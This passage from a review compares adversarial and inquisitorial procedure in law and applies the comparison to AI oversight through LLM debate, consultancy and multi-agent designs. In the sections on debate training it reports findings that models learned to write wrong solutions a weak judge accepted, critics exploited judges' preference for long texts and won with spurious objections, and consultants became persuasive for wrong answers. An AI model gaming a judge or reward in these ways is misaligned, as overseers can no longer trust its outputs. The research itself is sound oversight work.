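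The width of the range of acceptable settlements equals the legal costs that the two sides save by settling, which are 80 points under the adversarial procedure and 30 under the inquisitorial one. A more wasteful trial therefore leaves more to gain from a deal, much as damaging threats do.

Careful doctors paid about 20 points less under the inquisitorial procedure, close to the 25 that the Nash solution predicts. The Nash solution also predicts that careless doctors would pay 25 points more, but they paid slightly less. As in other bargaining experiments, the disagreement point moved the outcome less reliably than the theory implies.

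The students spent more on trials than the model predicts, especially after failed talks:

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per litigant, no settlement talks | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Spending per litigant after failed talks | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors, no settlement talks | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors, with settlement talks | 50.2% | 56.8% |

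When settlement talks failed under the adversarial procedure, the two sides together spent about 149 points on a dispute over 100 points. That procedure's higher settlement rate did not make up for this. Assuming no legal fees in settled disputes, the average dispute with settlement talks used up about 73 points under the adversarial procedure and 58 under the inquisitorial one.

Roughly half of all talks failed, although both sides could have gained from a deal every time. Partisanship may be one reason. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, they overestimated their side's chances, and a reminder to be neutral did not help. Suppose a patient and a careless doctor each overestimate their own result at trial by 20 points. Under the adversarial procedure,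 they would still see room for a deal between 40 and 80. Under the inquisitorial procedure, they would see none, because the patient would demand at least 90 and the doctor would offer at most 80.

The evidence that inquisitorial procedure makes doctors more careful is weaker. Without settlement talks, the difference in the share of careful doctors, 44.6% against 56.0%, was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the researchers accounted for the cost of care. Their formulas also predict no difference. Doctors should take care when it costs less than 42 points under one procedure and less than 47 under the other. Costs were multiples of ten, so none fell between these thresholds, and 37.5% of doctors should have been careful under both procedures. With settlement talks, the formulas predict a large difference, 12.5% against 37.5%, but the observed difference was small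 and not significant.

Guerra and colleagues also found that verdicts were more accurate under the inquisitorial procedure. This result follows partly from the game's design, in which the judge always helps the side that deserves to win. The model predicts that this side will win 52% of trials with a margin of 20 and 74.5% with a margin of 70. If the judge instead helped the wrong side 30% of the time, and both litigants knew which side that was, the figures would be about 51% and 60%. If the judge was wrong half the time, both would be 50%.

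The litigants' spending also gives the judge no information, since it only raises their chance of winning. The experiment is good evidence about the cost of competition between the two sides, but it cannot show whether competition brings out better information.

### Evidence from real courts

Researchers rely on laboratory experiments because the accuracy of real courts is hard to measure. As Damaska observes, nobody has an independent record of what happened to check verdicts against.

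Countries that change their procedure are imperfect natural experiments, because other changes may also affect their courts. *The War on Civil Law?* (Phillips, 2007) describes how Chile began replacing its inquisitorial criminal procedure with an adversarial one in 1997, in response to demands for democratic government after Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. If Chile's courts then became fairer, the cause could be the new procedure, the return to democracy, or both.

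The procedure also affects which disputes reach court. Under the adversarial procedure in the Lausanne experiment, disputes with careful doctors settled about 34 percentage points less often than those with careless doctors. Since about half the doctors were careful and 51% of disputes settled, this implies settlement rates of roughly 34% for careful doctors and 68% for careless ones. Careful doctors would then make up about two thirds of those who went to trial. The gap was smaller under the inquisitorial procedure, so comparing only verdicts would mean comparing different mixtures of cases.

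Real systems also combine adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Lind and colleagues likened their pairing of one partisan and one neutral lawyer to German criminal courts, where the defense lawyer works for the client but the prosecutor is less of an advocate than in America. Van Rhee notes that civil judges in England, as in much of continental Europe, now actively manage their cases, though English judges mainly manage the formal side. Comparing England with Germany therefore doesn't amount to comparing a passive judge with an active one.

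Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* (1998) avoided some of these problems by having Harvard Law School students try the same simulated car accident case under American and German procedure. The American-style jury and the German-style panel of judges both put 20% of the blame on the injured passenger and awarded him $10,000. The two American-style lawyers worked 64.5 hours in total, compared with 19.2 for the German-style lawyers.

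The extra work uncovered a reason to doubt one witness, a neighbor who testified that one driver had failed to stop at a stop sign. An investigator who interviewed her before the American-style trial learned that she was annoyed with this driver over damaged shrubs, and a lawyer questioned her about it in court. This never came out in the German-style trial, but the omission did not affect the result, because the judges found the evidence about the stop sign unconvincing and relied on the driver's clear view of the road instead. Murray warns that one simple case cannot show an advantage for either system.

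### How far the findings apply to AI systems

A fixed, equal computing budget would stop one agent from using more computation than the other, as a richer party can outspend its opponent in court, and would prevent overspending like that seen in Lausanne. But a strict cap would have removed the main benefit that Lind and colleagues found, because that benefit came from the losing side's extra search. A designer could instead allow more tests to an agent whose first results went against it, if there is reason to think those results were unrepresentative.

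The arbiter's ability also matters. Most of the judges in these experiments were students deciding unfamiliar cases, so the numbers may not carry over to a trained judge or a language model, though the pattern is still informative. Two presenters helped biased judges, but judges in adversarial procedures did worse when they had to interpret what the parties left unsaid. In the SAT experiments, people often did worse on hard problems than on easy ones, even with penalties and checks. This is less encouraging, because designers most need help with problems that are hard for the arbiter.

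AI systems may have an advantage over courts in verifying evidence. A court can rarely repeat the events in dispute, but a program can rerun a crash test and compare the result with the agent's report. If small penalties and occasional checks work on AI agents as they did on the human experts, a designer might need to verify only a fraction of the reports. However, competing experts who faced no penalties were useful only because some of them told the truth against their own financial interest, and an agent trained purely to win may not do so.

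The largest difference is the question being decided, because the laboratory judges mostly had to find a correct answer and a tradeoff between speed and safety has none. In 1978, Thibaut and Walker themselves distinguished disputes about the truth from conflicts of interest, which call for a just division between the parties. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific disputes and adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, in which they included all legal cases.

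The public seems to make a similar distinction. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) reports that people expect more truth from the inquisitorial system and more justice from the adversarial one. Their opinion of the adversarial system, but not of the inquisitorial one, also depended heavily on who won. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) reports three later experiments, which found that people do not treat all legal cases as conflicts of interest. They saw a murder with an unknown culprit, and the part of a trial that decides responsibility, as mainly about truth. They saw the part that sets the punishment as mainly about a just division. People were more willing to accept a court's decision when the procedure matched the purpose of the dispute.

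For the robot, this would favor having a neutral investigator estimate how many accidents each speed causes and opposing advocates argue over which speed to choose. But Sevier measured people's opinions of the procedures, so the results are evidence about whether users would accept the chosen speed, not about whether it would be a better compromise.

Courts sometimes have to put one value on the same scale as another, for example when they set damages for pain. In Murray's experiment, the German-style judges had to explain their award in writing and found this surprisingly difficult. Lacking a better method, they multiplied the passenger's $2,500 in medical bills and lost wages by five, then took off 20% because he had not worn a seat belt, which left $10,000. The jury, which did not have to give a reason, also awarded $10,000.

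## Language models that argue opposite sides

A debate between two language models is the closest artificial counterpart to adversarial procedure. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks one. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

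Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with difficult questions about science fiction stories. The judge could not read the story, so it depended on the debaters for evidence. Each debate had four steps:

1. The researchers gave both debaters the story and the question, and told one to defend the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.
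2. Both debaters wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified.
3. They wrote two more arguments each, after reading what the other had written in earlier rounds.
4. The judge read the transcript and chose an answer.

In the usual comparison, called consultancy, one model (the consultant) argues for a single answer and the judge asks it questions. Khan and colleagues gave the consultant 300 words per turn, so that the arguments came to at most 900 words under either procedure. They ran every consultancy for both the right and the wrong answer. The judges chose the right answer this often:

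| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right about 92% of the time. The verified quotations may also explain more of the gain than the arguments do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

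### A consultant is not a neutral investigator

Consultancy resembles the design with a single investigator, but the researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend. Since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. A neutral investigator would look at the evidence for both answers before recommending one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

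Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical of it. Participants judged contested claims about the disease before and after questioning either two opposing debaters or one consultant. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

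The average for consultancy combines two very different results. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that judges reached the right answer in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth, and in about 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, consultancy would match debate's accuracy if the consultant chose the correct side about 70% of the time.

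Kenton and colleagues compared consultancy and debate when a model could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it considers right. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Across nine tasks, the model chose the right answer for 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and weaker judges did better under open consultancy.

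Judges did notice the choosing model's mistakes much more often under debate than under consultancy, although they also rejected slightly more right answers. Suppose an opponent causes a judge to accept 90% of right answers instead of 95%, but to reject 50% of wrong answers instead of 20%. The opponent then improves overall accuracy only if the choosing model is right less than 86% of the time. Catching errors may still be worth some lost accuracy when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, because a model learns to repeat mistakes that earn a reward.

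When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with answering alone, debate helped most judges when they could not see the article, but otherwise it brought little or no improvement. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate lowered its accuracy on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges who could read the article did best of all, which suggests giving an arbiter the crash-test records whenever it can read them.

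### What an opponent adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a stronger baseline, in which a model called the proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. The debate version added a critic, which stated whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct.

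The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. These conditions could plausibly explain why the critic didn't help, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

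Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, which makes it more like a second reviewer than an advocate. The experiment supports having an independent check, but it does not show that the checker has to argue for one side.

A good objection doesn't help if the judge cannot follow it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in eleven of these the judge made a reasoning mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other debater's argument. The other twelve were about questions that tested common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer.

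### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of their human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim.

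Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This result agrees with Rahman and colleagues' findings and with the mock trial in which opposing presenters reduced the effect of an expectation of guilt. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' answers in a vote weighted by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, and discussion among the judges did not improve it further.

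Debate did not consistently help weaker language models as judges. When the researchers gave the judges no particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had found model judges about as accurate as people, and more accurate when they imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Whether debate helps a model judge therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the questions.

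### Training debaters to persuade

A model that learns to win debates might learn to tell the truth or to mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues approximated this training by having models write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. In debates, more persuasive models led to more accurate judgments, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more. In consultancy, accuracy fell, because consultants became especially good at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters brought a much smaller benefit across a wider range of tasks.

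Two years later, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on the judge's verdicts. In the baseline, a model solved mathematics problems, a weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable verdicts. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

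In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, and its reward in that role was the share of verdicts that went against the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The small gap between debate and the baseline understates debate's advantage, because accuracy under debate stayed near its peak as training continued. A designer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline model to get its peak accuracy.

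In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. Its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem. A 150-word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain difficult points. The researchers think models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

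Khan and colleagues had already limited the length of arguments for the same reason. They also showed each debate to model judges twice, swapping the debaters' order, because the judges tended to favor a particular place in the order. A system with a speed agent and a safety agent would need similar precautions, or the compromise could depend on which agent wrote more or appeared first.

### Groups and single models with equal computation

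In another kind of debate, the models have no assigned sides. They all answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and settle on a final answer, often by a vote. Most comparisons that hold computation equal test these cooperative debates.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small language models debated for three rounds. They scored higher than one model answering once, by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense. But they did no better than a majority vote over nine separate answers from one model. The debates also processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote, because the agents had to reread one another's messages.

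Two other studies found that part of the gain from debate remained when it was compared with majority voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested models on working out product attributes that a listing implies but does not state. With ten calls to the model for each method, debate reached 87.9% and a majority vote reached 86.7%. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate reached 70.0% on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.7% for a vote that used roughly the same computation. A mixture of five different models reached 71.4%.

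The table gives the advantage of debate in percentage points:

| | Over one answer | Over a majority vote | Resources given to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (average of 14 pairings) | 4.5 | −3.2 | As many answers as the debate had agents |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | 3.3 to 6.6 | None | As many answers as the debate produced |
| *MADIAVE* | 2.2 | 1.2 | As many calls to the model |
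| *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* | – | 1.3 | Roughly the same computation |

Later calls in a debate include the earlier messages, so methods that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation. The advantage in *MADIAVE* may therefore come partly from processing more text.

Tran and Kiela equalized resources another way, by limiting how much the models wrote while reasoning. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis of their experiment, the single agent led debate by 1.2 points with a limit of 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with limits of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. Debate led only at the smallest limit, 100 tokens. On this evidence, most or all of the apparent benefit of cooperative debate comes from extra computation.

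### Copies that drift into agreement

Models in a group often share the same base model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They can also change their answers to match one another. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven model judges, instructing some to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges watched a debate and then discussed it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answer.

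The table shows how often judges in the minority changed sides:

| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges that were copies of the same model abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. Judges in mixed panels abandoned wrong answers more often, but with three judges the difference between mixed and uniform panels could be due to chance. The researchers also gave judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds, which may have contributed. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found a similar benefit from variety. Mixed teams corrected 64% of the cases in which most agents had started with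 a wrong answer, compared with 43% for teams of identical models.

Instructions may not be enough to make copies of one model equally good advocates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, in debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. If one model plays both the speed agent and the safety agent but itself leans towards safety, the safety agent may argue better for reasons unrelated to the robot. Carro and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that judges can favor whichever debater speaks second, so they had their own debaters write at the same time.

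### Giving each agent its own objective

The most relevant experiment would assign a different objective to each agent, give a single model the same amount of computation, and score both results on every objective. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found only a few systems that come close to this design. The searches covered helpfulness against safety, cost against quality, agents for different stakeholders, software quality attributes, comparisons of Pareto frontiers, and moral parliaments, in which agents represent different ethical theories.

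In *QUARE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five agents, all copies of GPT-4o mini, write software requirements. Each agent was responsible for one quality, such as safety, efficiency or sustainability. For a self-driving car, the safety agent allowed up to 500 milliseconds to combine the sensor data, so that the car could check them thoroughly. The efficiency agent set the limit at 30 milliseconds. After three rounds, they agreed on a fast process that takes at most 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, with a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds running in the background when something looks wrong.

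This agreement is better than the midpoint of 265 milliseconds, which would have been too slow for the efficiency agent and too short for the safety agent. A single model might also have found this agreement, but the single-agent baseline had only one pass, with no revision. The baseline produced 14 requirements on average, compared with 35 for the full system. Five agents that did not negotiate covered the different qualities about as well as five that did, so the wider coverage seems to come from dividing the work rather than from negotiation.

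Negotiation resolved only a quarter of the conflicts the system detected. The rest went to a later step that uses priority weights, which are equal unless someone changes them. The system therefore used a weighted sum for most of its conflicts, even though it had separate agents. The evaluation measured how thoroughly the requirements addressed each quality but did not test how safe or efficient the resulting software would be.

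Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared their model, which learned by negotiating between opposing personas, with one trained alone for the same general standard of good conduct. The two met that standard about equally well, but the negotiating model resolved conflicts better in 100 new dilemmas. It had an advantage because those dilemmas closely resembled its training tasks. Neither the training reward nor the evaluation measured whether each persona achieved its own aim, so the results cannot show whether a compromise between cost and quality served both.

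*Debate2Create* (2025) comes closer to measuring tradeoffs. It uses language models to design simulated robots, with separate agents for the robot's body and for the reward that trains it to move. A single agent that did both jobs over repeated rounds improved its designs less. In three environments, *Debate2Create* also measured the volume of combinations of distance, stability and efficiency scores that the designs covered. Adding judges that each assessed one criterion increased this volume in all three environments. These judges were compared with having no judges, so a single judge that assessed every criterion might have done just as well.

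*Lark* (2025), a system in which agents weigh the interests of several stakeholders, lists comparisons with multi-objective baselines as future work.

Discussion can also shift a group's compromise even when its members haven't been given different objectives. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six language models rated how acceptable it is to violate a moral duty to increase overall welfare. They rated each dilemma alone and in groups of two or three that discussed it and tried to agree. The groups gave more weight to overall welfare than the models did alone. A designer who replaced one model with a group could therefore unintentionally change the balance between values.
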